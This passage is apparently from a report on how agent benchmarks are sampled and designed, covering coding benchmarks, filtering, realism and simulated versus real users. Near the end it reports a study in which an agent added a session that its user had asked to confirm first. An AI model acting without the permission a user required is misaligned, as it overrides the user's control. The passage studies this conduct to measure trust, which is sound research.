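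| FEA-Bench | Pull requests that add components such as functions or classes | Lowest centrality of the three |
| FeatBench | Pull requests that modify existing functions without adding or deleting any | Lower novelty than the other two |
| FeatureBench | Working code from which the authors removed at least 100 lines | Almost entirely additions |

On FeatureBench, the agent restores something that used to exist, so a novelty score near 1 doesn't mean the agent has to invent much. A team that mostly adjusts old code would learn more from FeatBench, even though the two benchmarks have the same label.

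The differences probably affect scores too. In all six configurations, successful runs tended to involve less widespread changes and less central code than failed runs. The association was modest, between 0.14 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. A filter that favours small, local changes would therefore probably raise scores. The study can't establish this, because the benchmarks also differ in their projects and in the hints they give the agent. FEA-Bench also supplies 1,401 of the 2,487 tasks, so it strongly influences any pattern in the pooled results.

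Shayanfar and colleagues advise teams to measure their own completed changes the same way and look for kinds of work that a benchmark lacks. They also warn against quietly dropping past changes that have no written request or no tests, because the remaining cases could be easier than the team's real work.

Their measurements concern task completion, but test labels are no more reliable for task selection. The tests labelled "proactivity" described earlier include recorded computer activity, constructed everyday scenes and multi-day simulations. An agent could score differently on two of them because the situations differ, even if its judgement is the same in both.

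### An older dispute about hand-picked questions

Psychologists have argued about this problem since the 1940s, when Egon Brunswik proposed representative design, in which researchers sample an experiment's situations from people's natural surroundings. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe a study in which Brunswik interrupted a graduate student at random moments of her day and had her name whatever was most conspicuous to her. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, applied the idea to overconfidence, the finding that people are surer of their answers than their accuracy justifies. They gave 80 students 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two West German cities was larger, using a random sample of cities. On the general-knowledge questions, average confidence was 66.7% but accuracy was only 52.9%. On the city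 questions, overconfidence was close to zero. Griffin and Tversky replied in 1992 that the city questions were simply easier, with 72% answered correctly. Juslin reported a result similar to the 1991 finding in 1994. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, compared results from 95 hand-picked sets of questions and 35 representative ones. Average overconfidence was 9 points on the hand-picked sets and 1 point on the representative sets. Among hard sets of equal difficulty, it was 10 points and 5 points, so difficulty explained part of the effect, but selection still seemed to matter.

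Scenario writers are tempted to choose surprising cases, such as a harmless-looking warning that brought down a website, over routine ones, such as a release note that nobody needs to read. In a benchmark full of surprising cases, the usual signs of urgency are misleading, so an agent that reads them sensibly will look worse than it would in ordinary work. These cases show where an agent's judgement fails, but not how often it fails in practice.

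### Drawing a better sample

The remedies for biased selection are mostly standard survey methods, but many benchmark designers don't use them. Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied on convenience sampling, meaning their designers took whatever items were easy to get. Only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling.

The first step is to name the use case. Slinko and colleagues define a target by its users, the product they use, the rule for including sessions and the period of measurement. For the shop in the payment example, this might be "the eight developers who maintain the shop, with an agent that can message them in their editor, during working hours in September". The period matters because people use agents differently as the products and models change. A team with no data of its own can use the closest public collection as a target, as long as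 the team says that the target is provisional.

The second step is to record what happens. Bui and Evangelopoulos recommend a shared chronological log of code changes, tickets, test results, messages and limited information about the developer's activity. The agent runs in shadow mode, where it makes decisions as usual and the system records them without showing them to the developer. The log also keeps messages that the agent considered but withheld, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it stayed silent deliberately or never noticed the problem.

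Shadow mode affects how a team should report silence. Suppose an agent considers 60 messages over 1,000 decision points and would send 20 of them. It would be silent on 67% of the messages it considered but at 98% of the decision points. Bui and Evangelopoulos want silence rates reported with the number of messages considered. The number of decision points is also needed, because an agent that notices very little can send every message it considers and still be silent at nearly every decision point.

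A log made in shadow mode can't show how the developer would have responded to a message, because the developer never sees it. A team comparing several agents should draw its test scenarios from the shared log of events rather than from one agent's list of ideas. A test built from that list would leave out problems the agent overlooked, and problems that only it noticed would count against its rivals.

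The third step is to draw decision points from quiet intervals as well as from alerts. A simple random draw would contain very few points where action is right, so the designers divide the log into groups, called strata, and draw a fixed number from each. Suppose the September log has 10,000 decision points, 400 with an alert and 9,600 without. The team draws 200 from each group, and annotators judge that action was right at 130 of the alert points and 5 of the quiet ones.

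This implies that the whole log contains about 260 opportunities among the alerts and 240 in the quiet intervals, which gives the 5% base rate used earlier. A benchmark drawn only from alerts would have missed almost half of the opportunities.

The last step is to reweight the results to the field mix. If $W_h$ is the share of the log that belongs to stratum $h$, and $\bar{x}_h$ is the agent's average score on the scenarios drawn from it, the estimate for the field is

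$$\sum_h W_h\,\bar{x}_h$$

Here the weights are 0.04 for alerts and 0.96 for quiet intervals. Each alert scenario represents two decision points, and each quiet scenario represents 48. The table shows the expected scores of the two agents from before.

| Scenarios and weighting | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 alert scenarios only | 79.5% | 70.5% |
| All 400 scenarios, counted equally | 70.1% | 79.9% |
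| All 400 scenarios, reweighted | 61.5% | 88.5% |

Adding quiet intervals puts agent B ahead, and its lead is much larger after reweighting than in the plain average. The estimate of missed opportunities is less certain, because nearly half of the total comes from five quiet scenarios. The team could look for more missed opportunities by dividing the quiet intervals further and, for instance, drawing extra points from the hours before someone filed a bug. This uses later events to choose scenarios, but the labels stay free of hindsight if the annotators can't see those events, and the weights correct for the extra draws.

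Weighting can't correct for situations that are absent from the sample. If September had no outage, the benchmark provides no evidence about outages. Slinko and colleagues suggest separately scored stress tests for rare situations with serious consequences, such as destructive commands. The team can then reject an agent that failed two of the ten outage scenarios, even if it handles ordinary weeks well.

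### Trace2Eval and the cost of filtering

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these ideas to task completion. The benchmark, published in November, started with about 20,000 sessions of real coding-agent traffic from June and July, drawn at random in roughly equal numbers per day. Of these, 14,603 concerned code. A model labelled each session by task type, usage scenario, technical domain and the user's role, with both a broad and a detailed label for task type and domain.

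An algorithm then chose 300 candidates with nearly the same mix. It gives every category a quota, so a category with 20% of the traffic gets 60 of the 300 places. At each step, it scores each remaining session by adding up the unfilled fractions of the quotas for its six labels, then picks the session with the highest total. Suppose the algorithm has filled 45 of the 60 places for web development and two of the three places for a rare type of user. Those two labels together add $15/60 + 1/3 = 0.58$ to a session's score.

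Shi and colleagues measured how closely each sample matched real traffic using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. A distance of 0.02 means that 2% of the sample would have to move to another category to match exactly. Across the six labels, the distance ranged from 0.006 to 0.023 for the 300 candidates and from 0.229 to 0.788 for 1,531 tasks pooled from three versions of SWE-bench. Bug fixing made up 67.4% of the SWE-bench tasks, 13.8% of the real traffic and 13.9% of the candidates.

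The match has limits, though. The model assigned a task type to only about half of the coding traffic, and the bug-fixing figures cover only those sessions. The algorithm balances each label separately, so it could choose the right number of bug fixes and the right number of students without choosing any students who were fixing bugs.

Shi and colleagues then screened the 300 candidates and kept 129. They removed requests that were unclear, too easy or too similar to others, and requests whose files or environments they couldn't rebuild. A model voted five times on each candidate, and people decided the close cases. The team matched quotas a second time to try to preserve the mix, but the published distances describe the 300 candidates before screening.

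The filters also change which tasks remain within each category, so even a perfect match on all six labels after screening would leave a problem. The benchmark could have the right share of bug fixes but include only the clear, substantial and reproducible ones. The effect on scores is hard to predict because the filters remove both trivial edits, which are easy points, and vague requests, which are likely failures. Tan and colleagues' study of maintainers had the same difficulty because it required clearly stated reasons.

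Filtering is reasonable because nobody can grade a request fairly if its essential files are missing, and a task that every agent completes costs money without helping to distinguish them. Even after screening, Claude Fable 5 earned about 92% of the available points in Claude Code on its first attempt, so easier tasks would have left less room to distinguish the strongest agents. But a benchmark that distinguishes agents well may not predict how they will do in everyday use, and one set of 129 tasks can't serve both purposes equally well.

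For task selection, a difficulty filter could distort the score more. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 decision points call for action. At 800 of the others, nothing is happening and every agent stays silent. A designer who keeps only the points where agents behave differently would delete those 800, raising the share that calls for action from 5% to 25%. A clarity filter would remove many of the remaining points where annotators disagree, which often require judgement.

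With stratified sampling, the designer could keep the easy cases in the benchmark without running all of them. The designer could draw 40 of the 800 obvious points at random and count each one 20 times. This would also reveal an agent that starts sending messages for no reason, which the filtered benchmark couldn't detect. Sampling can't recover cases that depended on lost files or private systems, so the designer should publish the number of these cases in each category.

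## Do tidy requests and isolated tasks raise agents' scores?

Filters that keep only clear, self-contained requests also make the remaining scenarios simpler than ordinary work. In most coding benchmarks, the agent gets a detailed request, somebody else has already found the problem, and the agent works alone on code that people have checked. In tests of task completion, each of these simplifications raises scores. To measure each effect, researchers have to remove one simplification and keep the rest of the task the same, and some experiments do this much better than others.

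### The same task in fewer words

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compared 718 opening requests from real coding sessions with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It found that 88% of the real requests contained little beyond a problem statement, compared with 7% of the benchmark ones. The comparison used only the first message of each session, so it leaves out anything a developer explained later.

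The researchers then turned 381 of the benchmark tasks into families of versions that share the same code, reference patch and hidden tests and differ only in the request. To imitate real prompts, they cut each request down to its problem statement, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link, and reworded it casually. Seven models attempted the original and shortened versions three times each in the same harness.

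All seven scored lower on the shortened versions, by an average of 6.4 percentage points (9.1 for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features). Some ranks also changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, from 1.0 point behind Qwen3.7 Plus to 0.5 ahead. That is close to a tie, but MiMo cost 6.5 cents per task and Qwen 16.1, so a buyer who trusted the original ranking could have paid more than twice as much for no benefit.

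With four of the models, the researchers also removed one kind of information at a time.

| Change to the request | Average effect on tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes: remove reproduction steps, environment details and miscellaneous information | −1.8 points |
| Bug fixes: then remove the desired behaviour as well | A further −8.0 points |
| New features: remove the motivation | −3.4 points |
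| Reword casually but keep all the information | 0.0 for bug fixes, −1.8 for new features |

All four models scored lower when prompts left out the desired behaviour. Leaving out the motivation affected them less evenly. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 points, while the others lost between 1.8 and 2.8. Casual wording made no statistically significant difference. Only about 5% of the real prompts contained the information that helped most.

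Some of the 6.4 points may reflect unfair grading, because a shortened request can omit something that the hidden tests still require, as with the underspecified prompts described earlier. The agents received only one message and couldn't ask about what was missing. The researchers also chose tasks whose original descriptions contained every kind of information, so shortening could remove more from them than from most tasks. These limits suggest that 6.4 points overstates how much terse requests reduce agents' success in everyday use. The experiment also left out the strongest models of the time, which might have handled terse requests better.

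The experiment isn't evidence about task selection, because nobody in it had to choose a task, but an agent ranking two tickets would also need to know what should happen and why somebody wants it. A selection benchmark could copy the design by keeping the facts and the reference action fixed and changing only how the tickets are written. If an agent then ranked a well-formatted ticket above a terse one with the same facts, its choice would depend partly on the writing.

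### Bugs that nobody has reported

An issue report describes a bug, which also reveals to the agent that one exists. In Active-SWE, Li and colleagues removed the reports. For their main tests, they ran 17 models in Claude Code on 400 of the 1,663 tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, fixed the recorded bugs in 20.0% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 came second with 18.5%.

These tasks differ from those in SWE-bench, so the low scores alone don't show how much the missing report matters. A smaller experiment measured this by giving models the same bugs with and without their reports. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 59% of the bugs with reports and 26% without them, while GLM-5.2 fixed 58% and 17%. Removing the reports widened the gap between the two models from one percentage point to nine.

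Even without a report, the agent gets a large hint from the list of files it is given to inspect, which Li and colleagues took from the human fix. In the tasks with one recorded fix, the typical codebase has about 900 files, but the typical list has only one. When they gave GLM-5.2 longer lists, its success rate fell from 15% to 10% with 20 extra files and to 2.5% with every source file in the project. These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a sample of about 40 tasks, so the lowest rate may represent a single success. Still, an agent that watches a whole repository works in conditions much closer to the test with every source file than to the one with the original list.

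The way an agent organises its search also affects how many bugs it fixes. Li and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 on two mature projects with ten recorded bugs each. It fixed none of the 20 when asked to review a whole project at once, and three when it went through a couple of files at a time.

Active-SWE scores bugs outside its records separately, using tests that the agent writes. In 75.0% of tasks, valid tests supported every bug that Claude Opus 4.8 claimed to have fixed. The share for GPT-5.5 was 65.5%. Human experts found that about half of Claude Opus 4.8's validated bugs matched recorded ones, compared with fewer than one in ten of GPT-5.5's. If the benchmark counted only recorded bugs, it would give no credit for most of the valid bugs that GPT-5.5 found.

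The rule that every claim needs a valid test favours agents that make fewer claims. If each claim had a 90% chance of passing, an agent that made one claim per task would pass 90% of tasks, and an agent that made three would pass 73%. GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 3.0 tests per task and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 1.2, so GPT-5.5's lower score doesn't necessarily mean that its individual claims were less reliable.

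Finding unreported bugs is part of task selection, since an agent can't choose work it hasn't noticed. But every list in Active-SWE includes at least one file with a recorded bug, so leaving the code alone is never the right answer. Agents are asked for "high-impact bugs", yet they get as much credit for a minor bug as for a serious one. An agent could therefore do well on Active-SWE and still rewrite working code in the test by Gloaguen and colleagues, or fix a trivial bug before a serious one.

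### Twenty requests in a row

Most benchmarks also restore clean, human-written code before each task, so an agent's earlier mistakes don't affect its later tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* introduces BOBA-Bench, in which the agent works on whatever code its earlier attempts left behind. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent gets each request in a fresh conversation and never learns whether the hidden tests passed. On average, ten models completed 95% of requests given in isolation but only 51% of chains.

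The two percentages count different things. A chain is complete only if the final code passes the hidden tests for all 20 requests. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed only

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

of the time, even if chaining did no harm at all. The agents beat that figure because they sometimes repaired an old mistake while working on a later request. In only 39% of chains did every request succeed at its own step without breaking an earlier test.

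A better comparison uses single requests on both sides. Within the chains, the models completed between 66% and 84% of requests, well below 95%. To find out why, the designers gave agents the same request on different starting code. When the code had passed all its tests, agents scored an average of one point lower on their own earlier work than on the developers' code. When the code contained a mistake that nobody had caught, the same request failed 9 to 19 points more often than on the developers' code. Undetected mistakes in the starting code therefore cause most of the extra failures, regardless of who wrote it.

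A little feedback recovered part of the loss. After each failed request, the designers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59% on average, although more chains then had an update that broke something that used to work. The agents could not reliably provide this check themselves. When they reviewed finished code, their verdicts were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

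Giving the agent no feedback is realistic when nobody supervises it, but less so for a team whose automated checks or users would expose some mistakes. The requests also follow a project's history but don't necessarily depend on one another. If each step relied on the last, an early mistake could do more harm.

The agent in BOBA-Bench works through a fixed list, so the benchmark doesn't test task selection either. But it suggests that when an agent picks its own work, checking yesterday's change may be worth more than starting a new ticket. Selection scenarios tend to leave out that option. Scenario writers should include it, and they can't test it fairly if they restore clean code before every decision point.

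### An office with 26 colleagues

Developers often have to get requirements from other people before writing any code. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 development assignments, each with 26 simulated colleagues and a different real repository. The agent starts with a brief handoff note and has to recover the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, some of which conflict. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

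The size of the assignments may also contribute to that gap, along with the office setting. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, spread over 60 files. The typical patch in SWE-bench Verified is 14 lines, according to BOBA-Bench. An assignment in SWE-CoWork also counts as complete only if all its tests pass. GPT-6 Astra completed eight assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven.

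Xuan reports a control experiment that separates the two explanations. Two models received the complete requirements at the start instead of having to collect them from colleagues. Their test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments. Scattered information therefore explains a good part of the failed tests. The low completion rate must have other causes, most likely the size of the assignments and the all-or-nothing rule, although with so few completions, a small effect on completion would be hard to detect.

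The records of Claude Opus 5.5's runs come closer to measuring task selection than the scores do. It sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Cornelißen adds that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. In 49 runs it stopped while part of the assignment was still open.

Returning to a postponed question and deciding whether to stop are both choices about what to do next, and a coding agent made them badly here. The evidence is limited because a language model classified the agent's behaviour and the detailed analysis covers only one model. The benchmark also has no reference actions for these moments, so we can't tell how often the agent was right to move on. A language model also played the colleagues, and real colleagues might have answered differently or reminded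 the agent.

*CooperBench* (2026) compares one agent building two features that could conflict with two agents that build one each and can exchange messages. Success rates were on average 30% lower when two agents shared the work. The features were the same either way, so the loss came from having to coordinate. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages and broke their commitments to each other. The benchmark dates from January 2026, so newer agents may coordinate better.

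### Added realism or added difficulty?

A scenario is more realistic when it more closely resembles the situations the score is meant to describe, and more difficult when agents fail it more often. Realism and difficulty often increase together in new benchmarks, but either can increase without the other.

In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between technical and organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains when the agent already has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from depending on other people for any of these. Their example is an employee who has to work out service dates for staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and several people, and some of the sources conflict. They found that only 118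 of 522 prominent benchmarks (23%) claimed to include any organisational condition.

SWE-CoWork adds both kinds of difficulty to SWE-bench at once. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping SWE-bench's correctness tests but dividing the evidence and permissions among several agents with different owners. If agents do worse on it than on SWE-bench, a harder definition of correct code isn't the reason.

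Choosing tasks for their difficulty also makes scores harder to interpret. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which simulates a day's work in a small organisation, kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once. Like the difficulty filters discussed earlier, this helps distinguish strong models but makes the pass rate a poor guide to performance on an ordinary day.

Agents can score well above zero in a realistic setting. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour workdays with 15 colleagues, a company handbook and events that force the agent to change its priorities. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, although 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. ORGWorld is closer to task selection than the coding benchmarks above because the agent has to reorder its work during the day. Its score still can't isolate that skill, since a day fails if the agent omits any required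 work or takes a prohibited action, and an agent with perfect priorities could therefore fail because it executed one task badly.

More realistic scenarios could raise task-selection scores, because in an ordinary week the agent should stay silent at most decision points, and many of these cases are obvious. A designer who takes a falling score as a sign of realism may add emergencies and conflicting messages until the scenarios no longer resemble a real working week.

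### The case for simple scenarios

Simplified scenarios are still the best way to find out why an agent fails. In real projects, terse requests might come from busier teams or concern older code, so a lower success rate on them wouldn't show that the wording caused the failures. Kim and colleagues could attribute the loss to the request because they held everything else fixed. The most informative results from BOBA-Bench and SWE-CoWork also come from controlled comparisons, though inside a complicated setting, and the headline scores would be easy to misread without those comparisons.

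Simple scenarios are also easier to repeat. BOBA-Bench ran each chain eight times per model, in a sealed environment that other laboratories can reuse. A team can't repeat a real working day with its developers under the same conditions. Barres and colleagues, who want more organisational realism, accept that holding the setting constant can be essential for measuring technical ability. They also note that it is harder to measure reliably and fairly when other people can change the situation while the agent works.

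Tests that change one thing at a time can miss failures that occur only when problems combine. An agent might cope with a terse request in clean code, and with a hidden mistake when the request is detailed, but fail when a terse request and a hidden mistake occur together. Designers therefore also need some complete, realistic scenarios to estimate how well an agent would do in use. The controlled versions help to explain the result.

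A selection benchmark could combine the two by including several versions of one situation. In the payment example, the reference action at the second step is to tell the developer that the old interface will soon stop working.

| Version | What changes | What it might mean if the agent stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy | One summary contains all the evidence | It doesn't recognise the problem even when the facts are in front of it |
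| Terse | The ticket names the old interface but doesn't explain why the team must replace it | It relies on well-written tickets |
| Scattered | The agent has to open the ticket, the build log and the chat thread itself | It doesn't look for the evidence or doesn't connect it |
| Busy | Two unrelated alerts arrive at the same time | It loses track when several things compete for its attention |

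If an agent notifies the developer in the tidy version but not in the scattered one, the team knows to work on how it gathers evidence. If the agent stayed silent in a single scenario that was terse, scattered and busy at once, the team couldn't tell which of these features was responsible.

In this design, annotators should label each version separately, without seeing the label for the tidy one. The coding experiments can mostly do without this check, because correct code usually stays correct when the request gets shorter, as long as the request still states what the tests require. The right choice between acting and waiting changes more easily. With two other alerts on the screen, an interruption is more disruptive, and some developers would want the payment warning an hour later.

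## Can simulated developers stand in for real ones?

An annotator can judge a single moment, such as whether a busy developer would want the payment warning now or in an hour. What the agent should do next depends on how the developer responds. If they dismiss the warning, the agent has to decide whether to raise it again, and if they say the migration is already finished, it should drop the subject. A test of timing and initiative therefore needs a user who responds to the agent. Asking developers to repeat the same week of work with each agent would be slow and expensive, so test designers often use a simulated user.

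A simulated developer can affect the agent's score because its replies change what the agent sees next. Some tests also count its approval as evidence that the agent chose well, so a simulated developer that approves too readily will give an overeager agent too high a score.

### How designers build one

A simulated user typically has a persona, which sets how much it likes to delegate, and a hidden state, which can include its goals and current trust in the agent. It also needs a way to decide whether to approve a proposal, and a language model to write its replies. The main design choice is whether fixed rules or the model should make that decision.

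In Proactivity-Gym, fixed rules decide whether the simulated user approves an agent's request. The request has to list every action the agent wants to take. A program compares the list with the persona, the simulated time, earlier decisions and the user's current trust, and then approves, declines or defers. A language model, Qwen 3.8-27B, then phrases the answer. If the wording sounds more generous than the decision, the agent still gets only the permission that the program recorded. Messages don't arrive while the user is asleep.

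In the monitor-shopping scenario, for example, the Reviewer wants the agent to get approval even to save a plan. The Planner lets the agent save the plan without asking but not place the £160 order, and the Operator allows both. All three want the agent to ask before it files a refund claim.

A simulated developer that follows fixed rules gives the same answer every time, and an agent can't persuade it to change that answer. But the program refuses any action it doesn't recognise, even one better than anything its designers thought of.

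In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a model to simulate the user and let it decide whether to accept an assistant's proposals. Their environment, PARE, tests phone assistants on 143 tasks, none of which is about coding. The simulated user has to work through the phone screen by screen. To send a message, it opens the app, finds and opens the conversation, and then writes. The assistant watches these steps, tries to infer the goal behind them and can propose to take over. The simulated user can accept or reject only while a proposal is waiting, and its instructions are to reject proposals that are vague or misread its intent.

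The simulated user can also ignore a proposal and look for more information. It sees only the beginning of a new email, while the assistant receives the full text. If the assistant immediately proposes a meeting, the user may open the email before answering. Nathani and colleagues treat this as a sign that the proposal came too early. The user put off answering 74.7% of proposals from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and 17.8% of those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A simulated developer could likewise open the build log before replying to the payment warning, but the test has to run long enough for the reply to come. PARE stops after ten turns, and at least 62% of the postponed proposals never got an answer.

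When a model makes the user's decisions, the choice of model affects the results. Nathani and colleagues ran four assistants on the same 50 scenarios, four times each, with three models playing the user. The table shows how often each assistant achieved the user's goal.

| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as the user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the user | Qwen 3 4B as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
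| GPT-5 | 37.0% | 25.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 26.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0% | 13.5% | 11.5% |

The success rates don't support the paper's conclusion that the assistants keep their relative order. Claude 4.5 Sonnet always had the highest share of accepted proposals, but its success rate was 10.5 points above Gemini 3 Flash's with one simulated user, equal to it with another, and 8 points below it with the third. The standard errors are below 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

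### Three days with 1,246 developers

Comparing simulated users with one another can't show which is closest to a real person. The largest comparison with real behaviour in coding is *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (Li, Jia and colleagues, May 2026). The study recorded 1,246 experienced developers for three consecutive days as they worked on their own industrial projects. A VS Code extension logged about 4.63 million events of eight types, including edits, cursor selections, terminal commands and requests to a coding agent.

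For each real recording, or trace, a language model generated a simulated one. It received the developer's job background, experience and main technologies, and had to produce a trace of the same length from the same eight types of event.

| | Real traces | Simulated traces |
|---|---|---|
| Most common events | Cursor selection (about 40%) and switching views (about 13%) | Editing and navigation |
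| Time between events | Two peaks, near 0.1 seconds and at tens of seconds | One peak, around 1 second |
| Order of events | Frequent switches between many activities | A few repeated patterns, such as one edit after another |
| Detours | Irrelevant files, repeated visits, undone edits | Rare |

In one real trace, a developer fixing a crash opens a configuration file and the README, adds a check, undoes it, writes another and then sees a test fail. In a simulated trace, a developer adds retry logic to a request, writes a test and runs it, all without mistakes. Some of this contrast may come from the tasks themselves, because the traces were matched on the developer's profile but not on the task. The difference in tasks is a less convincing explanation for the simulated traces' steady rhythm of one event per second. That rhythm also matters most for a test of timing, because an agent might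 use a long pause to speak up, and the simulated traces have few long pauses.

Li and colleagues then turned the real traces into a benchmark, ProCodeBench. A language model searched the traces for stretches of work with a clear purpose, and a filter kept those with substantial edits or an explicit request to an AI assistant. Two experts checked the remaining stretches. Of the 5,492 examples, 774 form the test set, although the results tables cover only 759. The assistant being tested sees the events so far and must describe what the developer intends to do. A judge model decides whether the description matches the annotated intention.

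The 13 baselines were seven language models that saw only the trace, four methods that also retrieved relevant code from the repository, and two agents that explored the repository with tools. With the trace alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on its first attempt in 13.6% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11.5% and MiniMax-M2.5 in 2.8%. Li and colleagues tested the other four models with every method.

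| Method | GLM-5 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 7.8% | 6.6% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| RepoCoder (retrieval) | 9.5% | 10.7% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| CodeRAG (retrieval) | 10.0% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 10.7% |
| GraphCoder (retrieval) | 11.1% | 14.4% | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| RepoGraph (retrieval) | 10.5% | 13.6% | 11.3% | 11.1% |
| SWE-Agent (agent) | 14.2% | 33.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
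| A-RAG (agent) | 16.7% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 15.0% |

GPT-5.4 ranked sixth of the seven models when given only the trace, but it scored 35.6%, the best result in the study, once it could explore the code. Coding agents can normally do this, so that score is a fairer figure for them than the single-digit ones, though each prediction took about 23 tool uses. A wrong prediction isn't always a bad suggestion, because a developer might welcome help with something they had not planned to do. Every example comes from a stretch in which the developer did substantial work or asked for help, so the benchmark can't measure whether an agent stays silent when it should.

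Li and colleagues suggest that simulated tests overestimate how well models predict intentions. They infer this from the higher scores that other researchers have published for simulated benchmarks, which use different tasks and scoring. They didn't run the 13 baselines on their own simulated traces, although the paired traces would make a direct test possible.

One of their experiments also makes it less clear that clutter is what makes real traces hard. Removing the cursor selections lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 0.8 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.3, and only the weak MiniMax-M2.5 improved, by 0.4. Removing the edits cut Claude's score from 13.6% to 4.2%.

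The training comparison is better evidence that the differences matter, because it used the same small models and the same real test cases throughout.

| Training data | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4-9B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Simulated traces | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Real traces | 5.8% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Simulated traces, then real ones | 7.6% | 6.5% | 5.2% |

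Training on simulated traces alone didn't help any of the models. The drops are small, about four or five test cases each, so it is safer to conclude that this training was useless than that it did harm. Training on simulated traces before real ones did help, but the models in the last row also had more training in total, and the study didn't compare them with models given an equal amount of extra real data.

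### The same agent with real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly compares simulated users with real ones in customer service, a comparison that is missing for coding. The study kept the agent and 165 airline and shopping tasks the same and changed only who played the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with 451 real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

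The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to supply details before the agent asked and rarely complained when it made a mistake. GPT-4o, for instance, wrote short messages in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people, and polite ones in 49%, compared with 15%. Using a more capable model didn't reliably help. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the differences they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

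Simulated users can make an agent's score too high or too low. In *Lost in Simulation* by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), an agent attempted 18 shopping tasks with both simulated and real customers. On the tasks where it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of the American participants. On the tasks where it failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Part of the second result is probably luck, since any group of tasks chosen for five straight failures will include some on which the agent would do better if it tried again. Even so, subtracting a fixed number of points from every simulated score wouldn't correct the error.

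Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding. Customers come to an agent with a request, while a developer who gets an unrequested message may be busy with something else. If simulated developers are as patient as simulated customers, they will show no irritation at a third interruption in an hour. The harm assigned to a false interruption in Horvitz's rule would then be too low, and the test would favour agents that interrupt too often.

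### What people accept on paper

Oh and colleagues also surveyed 24 students and six working professionals, all familiar with language models, using 14 scenarios, most adapted from Proactivity-Gym. In three of these, an agent offered useful extra work that competed with the user's current task. Participants accepted this help, which was correct, in 26.7% of responses. When the agent did the work during idle hours instead, they accepted it in 97.8% of responses, even though they would have to fix it the next morning.

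Those two figures combine the effects of timing and resources. In one scenario, the agent's extra work used up the AI allowance that the user needed to finish a job application that evening, and most people would refuse that at any hour. In another comparison, where the immediate help took no resources from the current task, threatened no deadline and needed only ten minutes of review, participants preferred idle hours in 64.4% of responses. People seem to value an undisturbed evening, but about a third of the responses favoured immediate help. One participant wanted to be awake to correct the agent if it went in the wrong direction.

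The participants also reacted strongly when an agent overstepped. In one week-long log, the user of a language-learning app asks the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session. On the fourth day, the agent adds a sensible session in a free slot and tells the user only afterwards. Across the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, even though its work was correct. Trust recovered by only 1.27 points when the agent returned to the agreed behaviour.

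They were more forgiving of an agent that asked too often than of one that acted without permission. When the user had required approval, 68.3% of choices favored an agent that asked first but produced incomplete work over one that acted without permission and did the work perfectly. When the user had delegated the job, only 15.0% favored an agent that acted on its own, as the user wanted, but produced incomplete work. The rest favored one that asked needlessly but did the work perfectly.

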